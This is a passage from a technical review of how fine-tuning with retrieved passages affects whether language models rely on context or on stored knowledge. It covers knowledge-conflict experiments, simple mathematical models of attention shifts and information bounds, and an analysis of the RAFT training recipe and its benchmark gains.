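Lee and colleagues tested storage more directly. They used GPT-4o to write a false answer and a matching false passage for each of the 29,000 training examples. They then trained copies of the model on the true or the false version, with or without passages, and asked each copy about both the true and the false facts. The copy trained on false answers without passages learned many of them and often stopped giving the true answers. The copy trained with the false passages as well learned fewer of the false answers and kept more of what it had known.

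This result changed the study's explanation for the weaker closed-book scores. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* had attributed them to gradual forgetting, but the 2026 version suggests that models trained with passages may encode less new knowledge. The new explanation fits the experiment better, though it does not explain why Uzunoglu and colleagues' 14B model fell below its starting point.

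There is reason to expect a model fine-tuned with passages to store less in its weights, because the passage already makes the answer easy to predict. When the loss is −log p, each training step raises the correct token's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.02 without a passage and 0.95 with one, the increase is proportional to 0.98 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, about one-twentieth as large.

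Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, observed this effect with 75 invented but plausible news items. They had Qwen 2.5 models write questions and answers about each item, then fine-tuned the models on them. The models learned the news well, especially items about mathematics and coding. But when they put the news item at the start of each training example, the models learned almost nothing they could use without it. The effect, which they call "contextual shadowing", appeared at every model size they tried.

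### Stored facts that a closed-book test can miss

Even so, a failed closed-book test does not prove that a fact is missing from the weights. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) first trained two copies of a small model on one set of countries, one copy with five different wordings and the other with only plain statements. They then taught both copies the capitals of other, fictional countries, using identical sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y". Both copies could complete "The capital of X is" for almost every new country. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", the copy trained on varied wordings answered 97.7% correctly and the other 0.0%.

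The second copy had still stored the capitals. When Jang and colleagues replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state that the familiar wording produced, its accuracy on the failing prompt rose from zero to 96.3%. Their experiment did not involve retrieved passages, but it shows that a closed-book test can be misleading if it uses only one wording. A model trained with passages might likewise store facts that it can state only when the prompt resembles its training.

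Uzunoglu and colleagues had trained their models with eight documents in every prompt, so the unfamiliar format of a prompt without documents might have lowered the closed-book scores. To check, they repeated the test with eight irrelevant documents, which restored the format without revealing the answer. The models trained on eight useful documents scored within half a point of their closed-book results. At 14B, for example, accuracy was 58.2%, compared with 65.7% for the model trained only with irrelevant documents.

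The researchers take this as evidence that the models had stored less. The result rules out the missing documents as the cause, but a model that has learned to look for answers in documents may do so even when they are irrelevant, instead of using its own knowledge. Briefly retraining the model on unrelated closed-book questions could help distinguish these explanations. If its accuracy on the original subject recovered quickly, it had probably stored the knowledge all along.

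Training with passages in the prompt does not always stop a model from storing their content. *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (2025) trained models on an artificial task with its rules in the prompt, and gradually removed the rules during training. The models ended with nearly perfect accuracy when the prompt contained no rules. Park and colleagues included the news in every example, so their models never needed to do without it. Removing passages from some examples may therefore preserve closed-book learning, although learning a few rules is a different task from storing thousands of separate facts.

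### Which parts of the model change

To see where the training had its effect, Uzunoglu and colleagues compared attention and feed-forward layers by measuring the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the weights. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, including from a passage to the answer. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, and earlier research links them to stored facts.

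They divided the average gradient in the feed-forward layers by the average in the attention layers. This ratio was lower when the model trained with eight useful documents than when it trained on questions alone, in all 20 combinations of size and subject, and the difference was statistically significant in 19. Training with documents therefore produced relatively larger gradients in the attention layers, which can carry information from documents to answers. Gradient size alone doesn't show what the model learns, however.

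The researchers then trained the three smaller models on eight useful documents, updating either only the feed-forward layers or only the attention layers. Attention training gave accuracy 2.2 to 9.0 points higher than feed-forward training with supporting documents and 5.9 to 12.0 points lower with misleading ones. This is good evidence that changes to attention make models rely more on context. The evidence about storage is weaker, since closed-book accuracy differed by only 1.9 to 2.9 points, and the difference was significant only for the 4B model.

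Dependence on the prompt does not develop in every task. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained tiny models from scratch to apply simple rules, with worked examples in the prompt, and then tested them with examples of a wrong rule. For operations on binary numbers and letter strings, models trained with more examples per prompt were more easily misled. The number of examples made no difference for digit-by-digit arithmetic, and little for a cipher that shifts every digit by the same amount. Gradients were also smaller in the two tasks where dependence grew, which the researchers interpret as a sign that following the examples was easier than learning the rule. If they are right, training on factual questions should be especially likely to produce this dependence, because copying a name from a passage is much easier than memorising it.

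They found a similar drawback in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from ordinary text. They trained models of 20 to 750 million parameters on the same quantity of text from long books and varied how much text the model could see at once, from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Closed-book accuracy peaked at around 2,048 tokens and then fell. When they filled the long windows with unrelated fragments, which they tested on the two smallest models, the error in predicting the next token stayed flat instead of first improving and then worsening. This suggests that useful distant text, rather than length itself, caused both the gain and the decline. They also use a quantity called the parametric information frontier to explain mathematically why longer context can reduce what the weights must store. These models were much smaller than those in commercial use, so the best length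 for a large model could be quite different.

### One mixed model or two separate ones

Researchers had already found that training a model to answer from passages can weaken its other skills. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) further trained Vicuna-7B, a model tuned for conversation, on summaries and on questions with passages. GPT-4 judged how well the model followed open-ended instructions, and its score fell by 37.9%. Much of the training material had very short answers, and a judge may rate shorter replies lower. When Wu and colleagues compared only replies of similar length, the fall was 22.0%, against 36.8% in the full sample, so length explained only part of the loss.

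Training in the opposite order also caused harm. After Wu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to answer from passages, they trained it on general instructions, and its score for staying faithful to the passage fell from 0.82 to 0.55 on summaries and full-sentence answers. *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* traces a similar decline to training examples whose answers make little use of the text the user supplied. Goyal and colleagues (2024) also found that context reliance can fall as instruction tuning goes on.

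Lee and colleagues found no general loss of ability, and their two copies of Llama 3.1 averaged almost the same on tests of language and common sense. This may be partly because they added passages to a varied set of instructions instead of training only on question answering and summaries. But most of their general tests were multiple-choice, so they would not reveal the poorer open-ended replies that Wu and colleagues measured.

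One compromise is to train a single model on examples with and without passages. Lee and colleagues kept the total number of examples fixed and included passages in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them. Accuracy with passages generally rose as the share increased, while accuracy without them fell slightly. An even split gave the best balance between the two.

Lee and colleagues got better results still by keeping two models and sending each question to the one trained with passages if the prompt contained a passage, and otherwise to the one trained without them. The pair averaged 56.7 over nine of the test sets, with and without passages, against 55.6 for the best mixed model. A LoRA version of the pair takes fewer resources to run, since both sets of added matrices can share one underlying model. It scored 54.5, against 53.0 for a single LoRA model trained on both kinds of data.

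The separate models' advantage is small, and part of it may come from the amount of training. Each separate model was trained on the full number of examples of one kind, while a model trained on an even split had only half as many of each. In the first version of the study, accuracy with passages rose steadily with more examples, so a mixed model trained on twice as much data might close some of the gap.

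The rule for choosing between the two models also depends only on whether a passage is present, not on its quality. A RAG system that searches for every question always has a passage, so it would send every question to the model trained to rely on passages, even when the search had failed.

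## Mathematical models and the experiments that test them

In the controlled experiments, models trained with useful passages relied on them more when tested after training finished. But Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tested models during training and found that context reliance can rise early and then fall, even when every training example includes a passage that contains the answer. They explain the fall with a simplified mathematical model of training. Other researchers have used mathematical models to study how much a language model has to store and when retrieved data improves training. All of these mathematical models leave out most of what happens in a real language model, so their conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions.

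### Context reliance rises, then falls

Goyal and colleagues studied instruction tuning, in which developers fine-tune a pretrained model on requests and good replies to turn it into an assistant. They tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three public datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca) and tested the models every 50 training steps. When they tuned Llama 2 on TULU, its context reliance rose from about 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%. Its average score on four standard benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, kept rising long after context reliance began to fall.

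The researchers measured context reliance on three sets of knowledge conflicts. For one of these sets, CF_Bio, they swapped names and other details in biographies of 500 real people, so that in one passage Enrico Fermi painted the *Mona Lisa*. The biographies share a fixed structure, so a simple program could make every substitution. This avoided the missed replacements that had left some of Longpre and colleagues' altered passages incoherent.

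CF_World_Facts contains passages ChatGPT wrote about invented events, with 400 questions about them. In one passage, an earthquake in 2030 leads the Afghan government to move the capital from Kabul to Herat. The position of the answer varies between passages, so a model can't do well by reading only the opening. Llama 2's context reliance on this set rose from 40% to almost 90% early in tuning on TULU, then gradually declined.

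CF_Quotes asks the model to end a familiar quotation with the wrong word, as in "Absence makes the heart grow heavy". Llama 2 did so 40% of the time before tuning and 70% at its peak. This set is less relevant to RAG than the other two because it has no passages and tests whether a model follows an instruction to depart from familiar wording.

### Ruling out simpler causes

The timing of the peak does not fit overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. On CF_Quotes the peak came well before the end of the first pass through TULU, when the model had not yet seen any example twice.

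During tuning, the model might also have memorised facts that contradicted the test passages. To check, Goyal and colleagues removed the 5% of Alpaca examples that mentioned countries or their capitals, then tested the model on altered passages about capital cities. Context reliance still rose and then fell, so the change affected facts that the tuning data did not contain.

Context reliance still fell when the researchers instructed the model to answer only from the context, and when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, so neither the prompt nor the training method explained the drop.

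Training only on the Alpaca examples that come with a separate context, about 30% of the set, produced the same rise and fall. The pattern therefore does not depend on the other examples, which might have taught the model to answer from memory. Training on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set in which every passage contains the answer word for word, also produced it. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the controlled experiments, because training on SQuAD closely resembles retrieval-aware fine-tuning with a perfect search engine.

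Goyal and colleagues also measured how well the model could predict each training answer without the context, then removed the quarter of examples it predicted best. After this change, context reliance barely fell on Alpaca and did not fall on SQuAD. The smaller amount of data is unlikely to explain this, since cutting Alpaca by about 70% in the previous test had not helped. However, they ran most of these checks only on Llama 2 7B.

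### Why training might change direction

Goyal and colleagues divide examples with context into two types, according to whether the model needs the context to answer. If a passage says that someone called Emmy played the violin, the model needs the passage to answer a question about her instrument. If the passage says the same about Einstein, it may be redundant because the model already knows the answer.

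Their mathematical model is a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Its input has three tokens, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital", which stand for the context, the subject and the relation that the question asks about. Let a be the share of attention on the context, with the rest on the subject. Let u be how strongly the context token points to the right answer, and k how strongly the subject does, through a fact stored in the weights. The right answer then gets the score

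score = a × u + (1 − a) × k

and a higher score gives it a higher probability p.

Training reduces −log p. Raising the score reduces this loss at a rate of 1 − p, and raising a changes the score at a rate of u − k. Because attention shares must stay between 0 and 1, a itself moves at a rate proportional to a(1 − a). Multiplying the three gives the push that one example exerts on attention:

push towards the context ∝ a(1 − a) × (1 − p) × (u − k)

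Each training example shifts attention towards whichever source, the context or the subject, points to the answer more strongly, and the shift is larger when the model still gets the answer wrong. At the start, the model does badly on examples that need the context and well on those where the context is redundant, so the examples that need it have more influence and attention moves to the context. As the model learns to answer them, their influence weakens, and the other examples can shift attention back to the subject.

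To illustrate when this happens with invented numbers, suppose u is 4 for both types, k is 0 for the essential example and 6 for the redundant one, and p = 1/(1 + e^(2 − score)). The table omits the factor a(1 − a), which is the same for both.

| Stage | a | k, essential example | Push, essential | Push, redundant | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0 | +2.00 | −0.09 | +1.91 |
| Model reads the context | 0.9 | 0 | +0.67 | −0.20 | +0.47 |
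| Model has also stored part of the answer | 0.9 | 3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | −0.07 |

Here, learning to read weakens the push towards the context, but the push reverses only when the model also starts to memorise the answers to the essential examples, which makes their context less necessary. Goyal and colleagues prove that the first training step starts this memorisation if the weights that store facts are free to change.

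Their main theorem derives the reversal differently, with those weights frozen. After one large training step, attention on the essential examples is so close to its limit that a(1 − a) is nearly zero for them. This product is still larger for the redundant examples, so they dominate the next step. For a test question whose context contradicts a stored fact, the model's preference for the context answer rises after the first step and falls after the second.

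The proof covers only those two steps, at a learning rate chosen to produce the effect. With small steps, frozen facts and one value of a for all examples, attention would move to the point where the two pushes balance and stay there. The real decline lasted for hundreds of steps, so gradual memorisation seems the more likely cause, though the researchers did not separate the two possible causes.

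The theorem also needs several assumptions about the data and the model before tuning:

- Each subject has one answer and appears once in the training data, and at least as many examples have essential context as have redundant context.
- The vectors that represent tokens have equal length and are unrelated to each other, except that all subjects share one component and all context tokens share another.
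- Attention starts out evenly split between the context and the subject, with none on the relation.
- The context and the subject lend equal support to each wrong answer.
- In redundant examples, the stored fact points to the answer more strongly than the context does.

The shared components let a shift in attention learned from one example carry over to others, which agrees with the test on capital cities. The last assumption is the most doubtful for RAG, because a passage that clearly states the answer may be a stronger guide than the model's memory. In that case, even a redundant example pushes attention towards the context.

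Consistent with the general pattern, Llama 2's average attention to the context in CF_World_Facts rose and then fell during tuning on Alpaca. Goyal and colleagues do not treat this as proof of the mechanism, because information from the context also spreads to other tokens in a deep network.

The remedies tested had limited success. Filtering out redundant examples requires data that separates the context from the request, but many instruction datasets mix the two. Training only the weights that direct attention, so that the other weights could not store new facts, improved context reliance on CF_World_Facts but not on CF_Bio or CF_Quotes, and it could lower benchmark scores. Adding altered passages to Alpaca helped on CF_Bio, which resembles them, but not on CF_Quotes, and it cut accuracy on SQuAD from 76% to 62%.

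### Short claims and full passages

Newer models also follow false claims in their context less after instruction tuning, but mainly when the claim is brief. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three small models. Each prompt stated a false fact either in a single sentence ("Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball") or in a short passage with supporting details, such as Messi being drafted into the NBA.

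| Model | One sentence, pretrained | One sentence, tuned | Passage, pretrained | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning cut context reliance by 41 to 50 points when the context was a single sentence, but by at most 12 points when it was a passage. Retrieved text usually looks more like the passages, so the loss may matter less in RAG than Goyal and colleagues' results suggest. The loss may also be useful, because a tuned model that rejects an unsupported falsehood is more accurate. The comparison includes only the start and end of tuning, so it can't show whether reliance peaked in between.

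Pandere and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that determine whether a model uses the context or its memory. Largely the same heads mattered before and after tuning. When they switched off the five heads that most favoured the context, the pretrained models' context reliance on single sentences fell by 31 to 83 points, while switching off random heads had almost no effect. Tuning mainly changed the influence of existing heads. This fits a model in which training shifts attention between two available sources, although it does not show which training examples caused the shift.

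### Less attention to the user's text

A tuned model may also overlook text that doesn't conflict with what it learned in training. *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* tests this by hiding a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asking the model to find it. The paper compares the pretrained and tuned versions of eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Most made more errors after tuning.

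Much of the loss depended on the chat template, the markers that label which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Llama 2 13B Chat recovered 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it. Both tests used the same tuned weights, so the model had kept the ability to find the sentence but used it less when the template labelled the text as the user's. RAG systems often put retrieved passages in the user's turn, so the same loss could occur there.

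With the template, the models gave less attention to the user's text and more to the assistant's. The researchers then raised attention to the user's text by hand, which lifted the 13B model's score to 93.8%. The same change slightly lowered accuracy on DROP, a test that requires calculations on facts from a passage. The 13B model's gain is some evidence that attention contributes to the problem, but it made up less than half of the loss.

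Like Goyal and colleagues, the researchers blame training examples that a model can answer with little help from the prompt. They scored each example by how strongly a small tuned model attended to the user's text while processing the reply. At the threshold they chose, only 10% of the examples in ShareGPT, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM depended strongly on that text.

Their remedy keeps all the examples but adds a special token to the requests that depend on the user's text. Users can then add the token when they want the model to read closely. The researchers tuned three models on each of the three datasets, and the token raised SQuAD scores in all nine cases, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. The largest gain on the hidden-sentence test was from 33.8% to 70.1%, for Llama 2 7B tuned on ShareGPT. But that model's rating for general conversation fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10, and two other ratings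 also fell. The models may have learned to associate the token with other habits in the marked examples, such as their style, as well as with closer reading.

The same kinds of training examples cause trouble in both studies, but the studies measure different effects. One measures how well a model finds a hidden sentence, and the other measures whether it favours a passage or its memory when the two conflict. A model could get worse at finding the sentence without changing which source it favours.

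### The least a model has to store

Passages can also reduce how much a model has to keep in its weights. Uzunoglu and colleagues express this as the "parametric information frontier". Let τ stand for the task, meaning the facts or rules behind the data, and W for the trained weights. The information that the weights hold about the task is

I(W; τ) = H(τ) − H(τ | W)

where H(τ) is the uncertainty about the task and H(τ | W) is the uncertainty that remains once the weights are known. For a context of k tokens, the frontier is

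I_k(ρ) = the minimum I(W; τ) needed to keep the expected error at or below ρ

The minimum covers every possible way of setting the weights and of using them to make predictions. (Strictly, it is an infimum, a lower limit that no single model need reach.)

Suppose the capital of an invented country is equally likely to be any of eight cities. A model that must always name it correctly without a passage needs 3 bits of information in its weights, because 2³ = 8. The weights need to supply only 1 bit if a passage narrows the choice to two cities, and none if the passage names the capital.

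The proposition states that this minimum cannot rise as the context grows. Take a context of k tokens and a longer one of m tokens that contains it. Any model that meets the error limit with the short context can also meet it with the long one, by discarding the extra text and making the same predictions from the same weights. Every solution for the short context is therefore available for the long one. Adding further solutions cannot raise the minimum, so

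I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ)

This shows only that a model *can* store less when it has more context. The proof does not involve a training algorithm, and training may leave far more in the weights than the minimum. A model could both read the capital from the passage and memorise it. The two sides can also be equal, for example when the extra text is irrelevant.

The proposition also does not predict forgetting. A model that already knows the capital can keep that fact without losing accuracy, so the lower minimum does not explain why Uzunoglu and colleagues' largest model did worse without documents than it had before fine-tuning. The proof assumes that a model can ignore extra text perfectly, but real models often make mistakes when distractors are present.

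### When retrieval chooses the training data

In *Retrieval-Guided Fine-Tuning as Noisy Estimation*, Lad and Hao (2026) study the use of retrieval to select extra training examples. The model never receives these examples as passages when it makes a prediction, so the results do not apply to context reliance. They are relevant to a developer who searches a large collection for material to add to a small training set.

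Lad and Hao use linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. Each of K tasks has its own weights and a dataset of n examples, and every outcome includes random noise of variance σ². The developer has m examples of the target task and wants to add that task's dataset, but the search picks the wrong dataset with probability δ. They assume that fine-tuning finds the weights with the smallest total squared error on the combined data (the least-squares solution).

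Let Δ be the distance between the target task's weights and those of the most similar other task. The expected squared error, beyond the noise that no model could predict, is at least

σ²d/(m + n − d − 1) + δ × (n/(m + n))² × Δ²

The first part is the error from limited data, and it shrinks as the developer adds examples. The second is the error from sometimes adding the wrong dataset. Lad and Hao also prove an upper limit with the same two parts, in which the error from a wrong choice depends on the least similar task.

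Retrieval accuracy depends on how different the tasks are. Lad and Hao analyse a search that estimates the weights for each dataset and picks the dataset whose estimate is closest to the target's. Once Δ² exceeds a constant times σ²d/n, their upper bound on the probability of a wrong choice falls exponentially as the tasks move further apart relative to the noise, except for a small term that does not shrink with distance. With more datasets to choose from, the tasks must be further apart for the search to stay reliable.

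The main theorem says that adding the retrieved dataset gives a lower expected error than either training on the target examples alone or training on every dataset together when

δ < min(δ_target, δ_full)

The limit for beating target-only training is

δ_target = [(m + n − d)² / (C₂n²Δ_max²)] × σ²d × [1/(m − d − 1) − C₁/(m + n)]

Here Δ_max is the distance to the least similar task, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first bracket shrinks as the harm from a wrong dataset grows, and the final bracket reflects the benefit of more data. The other limit, δ_full, replaces that benefit with the advantage over training on everything, including examples from the wrong tasks. Both limits must be positive, and δ_full also requires that the other tasks do not differ from the target in strongly opposing directions.

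Lad and Hao do not give values for the constants, so a developer cannot calculate these limits for a real system, but the lower bound on the error allows a rough check. With d = 20, m = 50, n = 200 and σ² = 1, training on the target examples alone gives an error of 20/29, or about 0.69. If Δ² = 4, adding the retrieved dataset gives an error of at least 0.09 + 2.56δ, so the search must be wrong less than about 24% of the time to be worth using. If Δ² = 16, this maximum falls to about 6% because each mistake adds more error, although mistakes should also be rarer when the tasks differ this much.

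A second analysis assumes that retrieved examples get noisier further down the search ranking. With more examples, least squares still improves, but a simple, untrained attention calculation that gives every example equal weight gets steadily worse, even when the search finds the right task. Weighting the examples by their reliability corrects this. Least squares does well partly because Lad and Hao make the inputs vary more at lower ranks, at the same rate as the noise grows, which keeps the noisier examples informative.

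### When passages teach reading and when they teach recall

Goyal and colleagues' findings appear to conflict with the controlled experiments, in which training with passages increased context reliance. This is partly because Goyal and colleagues compared one model with itself at different points in training, whereas Lee and colleagues compared two copies at the end of training. A copy trained with passages could rely on them more than the other copy does but less than it did earlier in training.

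The rest of the difference may come from how much the passages added. A measure of this for one training example is

log₂ p(answer | question, passage) − log₂ p(answer | question)

If a passage raises the probability of an obscure name from 0.02 to 0.95, it supplies about 5.6 bits, and the model can greatly reduce its loss by learning to read the passage. If the model already gives the answer a probability of 0.90 without the passage, the same passage supplies less than 0.1 bits, so further training on that example rewards recall about as much as reading. A passage without the answer may supply nothing, as with the poor search results that made Longpre and colleagues' T5 rely more on memory.

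Goyal and colleagues' filter used only the second term, the probability without the passage. That was enough for SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer. With real search results, the same filter would keep obscure questions whose passages are useless, so a developer would need to check both terms.

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, give a more general account of the switch from reading to recall. Their mathematical model combines a predictor g that uses only stored knowledge with a predictor h that uses only the context:

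prediction = α × g + (1 − α) × h

The value of α can differ for every input, and training moves it towards whichever predictor has made smaller errors. With C possible answers and N training examples of the same question, the avoidable error of the memory predictor g shrinks roughly as (C − 1)/2 × (log N)/N. For ten possible answers, that is about 1.04 after 10 examples and 0.03 after 1,000. The error of the context predictor h stays above a fixed minimum if the context includes distractors. The model therefore uses the context for rare questions and memory for those it has seen often enough, and distractors make it switch to memory after fewer examples.

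Small transformers trained on artificial data behaved much as this account predicts. They learned to use the context and then stopped as the training set grew, sooner for common categories than for rare ones. When the inputs were noisy enough to make memorising unreliable, they kept using the context. Chan and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where people live. When a prompt stated a different city from the one in the training data, the model always gave the prompt's city before tuning but sometimes gave the memorised city afterwards. The test was tiny and the training examples had no passages, but it shows that storing a fact can weaken a model's use of context about that fact.

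Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, describe a similar division in trained language models, which tend to rely on their weights for high-confidence facts and on the context for less familiar ones. The order in which these two behaviours develop can vary. *On the Importance of Gating* (2026) analyses a simplified version of Mamba, a language model design that uses gates to control which information it carries forward. The model quickly learned to use the context when gating was weak at the start, but with strong gating it relied on memorisation first and recovered its use of context later.

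The evidence that training on redundant passages teaches recall is strongest for Llama 2 7B, where removing the most predictable examples largely prevented the fall on two datasets. Other results fit this explanation less well. In the first version of Lee and colleagues' study, training on ordinary facts seemed to teach reading better than training on contradictory or invented ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model could already answer most of the test questions without documents, so many of the documents it trained on were probably redundant, yet training still made it more likely to accept misleading documents.

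Goyal and colleagues' equation suggests a reason, because in it redundant examples shift attention towards memory only when memory is a stronger guide than the context. Each of Uzunoglu and colleagues' training examples contained eight supporting sentences, which may have been a stronger guide than memory even for familiar facts.

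## Trials of training with distractors and missing answers

To prepare models for imperfect searches, several research teams have added distractors to their training data and left the answer passage out of some examples. Some started from RAFT (retrieval-augmented fine-tuning), a recipe Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. Models trained this way usually score higher, but much of the gain seems to come from learning how to write an acceptable answer, which has little to do with bad searches.

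### How RAFT builds a training example

Each RAFT example has a question, several documents and a target answer. A fraction P of the examples contain the answer passage among distractors, and the rest contain only distractors. Zhang and colleagues usually combined one answer passage with four distractors. The target answer is a short piece of reasoning that quotes the relevant passages word for word, followed by the final answer. GPT-4 wrote this reasoning from the question, the documents and the correct answer.

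One of their questions, which needs two answer passages, asks for the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The middle column below follows their published example, and the right-hand column applies the rest of the recipe to the same question.

| | Answer passages included | Answer passages left out |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The Oberoi family is known for The Oberoi Group; The Oberoi Group has its head office in Delhi; a Ritz-Carlton complex stands in central Jakarta; other distractors | The Jakarta passage; other distractors |
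| Target | Quotes the passage about the family, quotes the passage about the head office, concludes "Delhi" | The same |

Averaged over the training set, the quantity that training reduces is

P × [−log p(target | question, answer passage, distractors)] + (1 − P) × [−log p(target | question, distractors)]

RAFT uses the same training target whether or not the context includes the source document. Taken literally, this means a model given only distractors must learn to produce "Delhi" along with quotations from documents it cannot see. Zhang and colleagues intend this effect, which they describe as "compelling the model to memorize answers instead of deriving them from the context". They compare the training to studying for an open-book exam. RAFT deliberately trains reading and recall together, which makes sense for a company whose staff will keep asking about the same manuals.

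Even a small share of examples without the answer can have a large influence on the model. Suppose P is 80%, and the right name again has a probability of 0.95 with the answer passage and 0.02 without it. The examples with the passage contribute 0.8 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.04 to the change in the model, and those without it contribute 0.2 × (1 − 0.02) = 0.196. One fifth of the data would then contribute about five times as much to the change as the other four fifths.

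Later papers sometimes use the name RAFT for something other than this recipe. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026), it means training on whatever four chunks the search returns. *RAFT: A Stateful Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Troubleshooting Agents* (2026) describes an unrelated system.

### Where RAFT's gains came from

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on yes/no questions about medical research (PubMed), questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA), and requests for code that calls models from three online libraries. The scores below are percentages.

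| Model | PubMed | HotpotQA | HuggingFace | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, no passages | 56.5 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Untuned, with passages | 58.8 | 0.03 | 26.43 | 8.60 | 43.06 |
| Tuned on question-answer pairs, no passages | 59.7 | 6.38 | 61.06 | 84.94 | 86.56 |
| Tuned on question-answer pairs, with passages | 71.6 | 4.41 | 42.59 | 82.80 | 60.29 |
| RAFT without reasoning, with passages | 68.30 | 25.62 | 59.07 | 86.56 | 83.21 |
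| RAFT, with passages | 73.30 | 35.28 | 74.00 | 84.95 | 86.86 |
| GPT-3.5, untuned, with passages | 71.60 | 41.5 | 29.08 | 60.21 | 65.59 |

The model fine-tuned on question-answer pairs scored lower with retrieved passages than without them on every dataset except PubMed. The largest drop was 26 points, on TensorFlow Hub. RAFT scored higher than this model on all five datasets when both were given passages.

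A developer whose model gets worse with passages can leave them out, though, so it is fairer to compare RAFT with the better of the two question-answer rows. On that comparison, RAFT was ahead by 28.9 points on HotpotQA, 12.9 on HuggingFace and 1.7 on PubMed, and level on Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub. A model without passages already scored about 85% on those two libraries, so retrieval could add little. The table has no score for RAFT without passages, which would show how much it had memorised.

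GPT-4's reasoning accounts for much of the remaining advantage. Including it in the training targets raised RAFT's score by 14.9 points on HuggingFace and 9.7 on HotpotQA, but lowered it by 1.6 on Torch Hub. Without it, RAFT beat the better of the question-answer results only on HotpotQA and, narrowly, Torch Hub. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on answers alone lets the loss fall too quickly and makes training unstable. The model may also have learned some of GPT-4's skill at working through a question.

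The comparison with the untuned model is the least informative. With passages, that model scored 0.03% on HotpotQA while GPT-3.5 scored 41.5%, and Zhang and colleagues attribute its low scores to answers in the wrong style. In the later *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Llama 2 model to give short answers on HotpotQA, but paired each training question with a passage that belonged to a different question. The model's score still rose from 3.3% to 31.0%. This training cannot have rewarded the model for finding answers in passages, so it must mostly have taught the format and let the model use a reading ability it already had.

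Zhang and colleagues also tested RAFT on the same document collections they used to train it. They say this is the only case they care about, so their results don't show what happens when the documents change.

### How often to leave out the answer passage

Including the answer passage in every training example does not always give the best results. Zhang and colleagues varied P, the share of training examples that contain the answer passage, from 0% to 100% on Natural Questions, TriviaQA (a set of trivia questions) and HotpotQA. The best value was 40%, 60% or 100%, depending on the dataset.

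Every test prompt in the sweep contained the answer passage and four distractors, so this is weaker support for leaving out the passage during training than it seems. Any benefit therefore came from something other than coping with failed searches. The model may have remembered the collection better, since it was tested on the documents it had studied. An operator whose search often fails would need to repeat the sweep with answers missing from the test prompts as well, and might choose a different P.

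Zhang and colleagues separately varied the number of distractors used in training, this time testing the models on two to ten documents from a real search. Training on the answer passage alone usually gave worse results than adding distractors. Three distractors worked best for Natural Questions, and one worked best for HotpotQA. The comparison did not include four distractors, the number they usually used.

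Ding and colleagues ran a similar comparison that included a newer model. Each training prompt contained three passages, and they replaced answer passages one at a time with passages drawn at random from the top 20 search results. Average accuracy over four sets of questions rose steadily, from 42.0% to 43.8% for Llama 2 7B and from 45.5% to 47.0% for Llama 3 8B. Passages from the top 20 often contain the answer too, so this is not a comparison of P = 100% with P = 0%. The results suggest that ordinary, uneven search results make better training material than hand-picked passages.

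*DACL-RAG* (2025) similarly found that models always shown the answer passage in training learned to extract answers but did worse with ordinary retrieval. The paper recommends changing the mixture of passages during training, with answer passages especially useful early on.

### What the model should learn when the answer is missing

RAFT trains a model to recall the missing answer. If the model has never stored the fact, it may learn to state things without evidence. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, tried to avoid this. Of their single-step questions, they kept only those that GPT-3 could answer without a passage, assuming that a smaller model would probably know many of the answers too.

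In one trial, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on at most 1,000 questions from each dataset. Each question came with one of three passages, chosen with equal probability: the top Google result, a result ranked around ninth, or the top result for a different question. The model was trained to give the right answer in every case. Before this training, random passages lowered its accuracy by more than 10 points on average. Afterwards, it had learned to fall back on its memory when given random passages, and did about as well with them as a model trained and tested without any passages.

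Refusing to answer is the safer choice when the documents are confidential. Shi, Kazda and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM-Powered EDA Assistants with RAFT*, built an assistant for chip designers at IBM, some of whom are not allowed to see certain design guides. The search step hides those guides from them, but a model that has memorised the guides could still reveal their contents. Shi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,205 questions with ten retrieved chunks each. They then removed the source document's chunks from 100 of the training questions.

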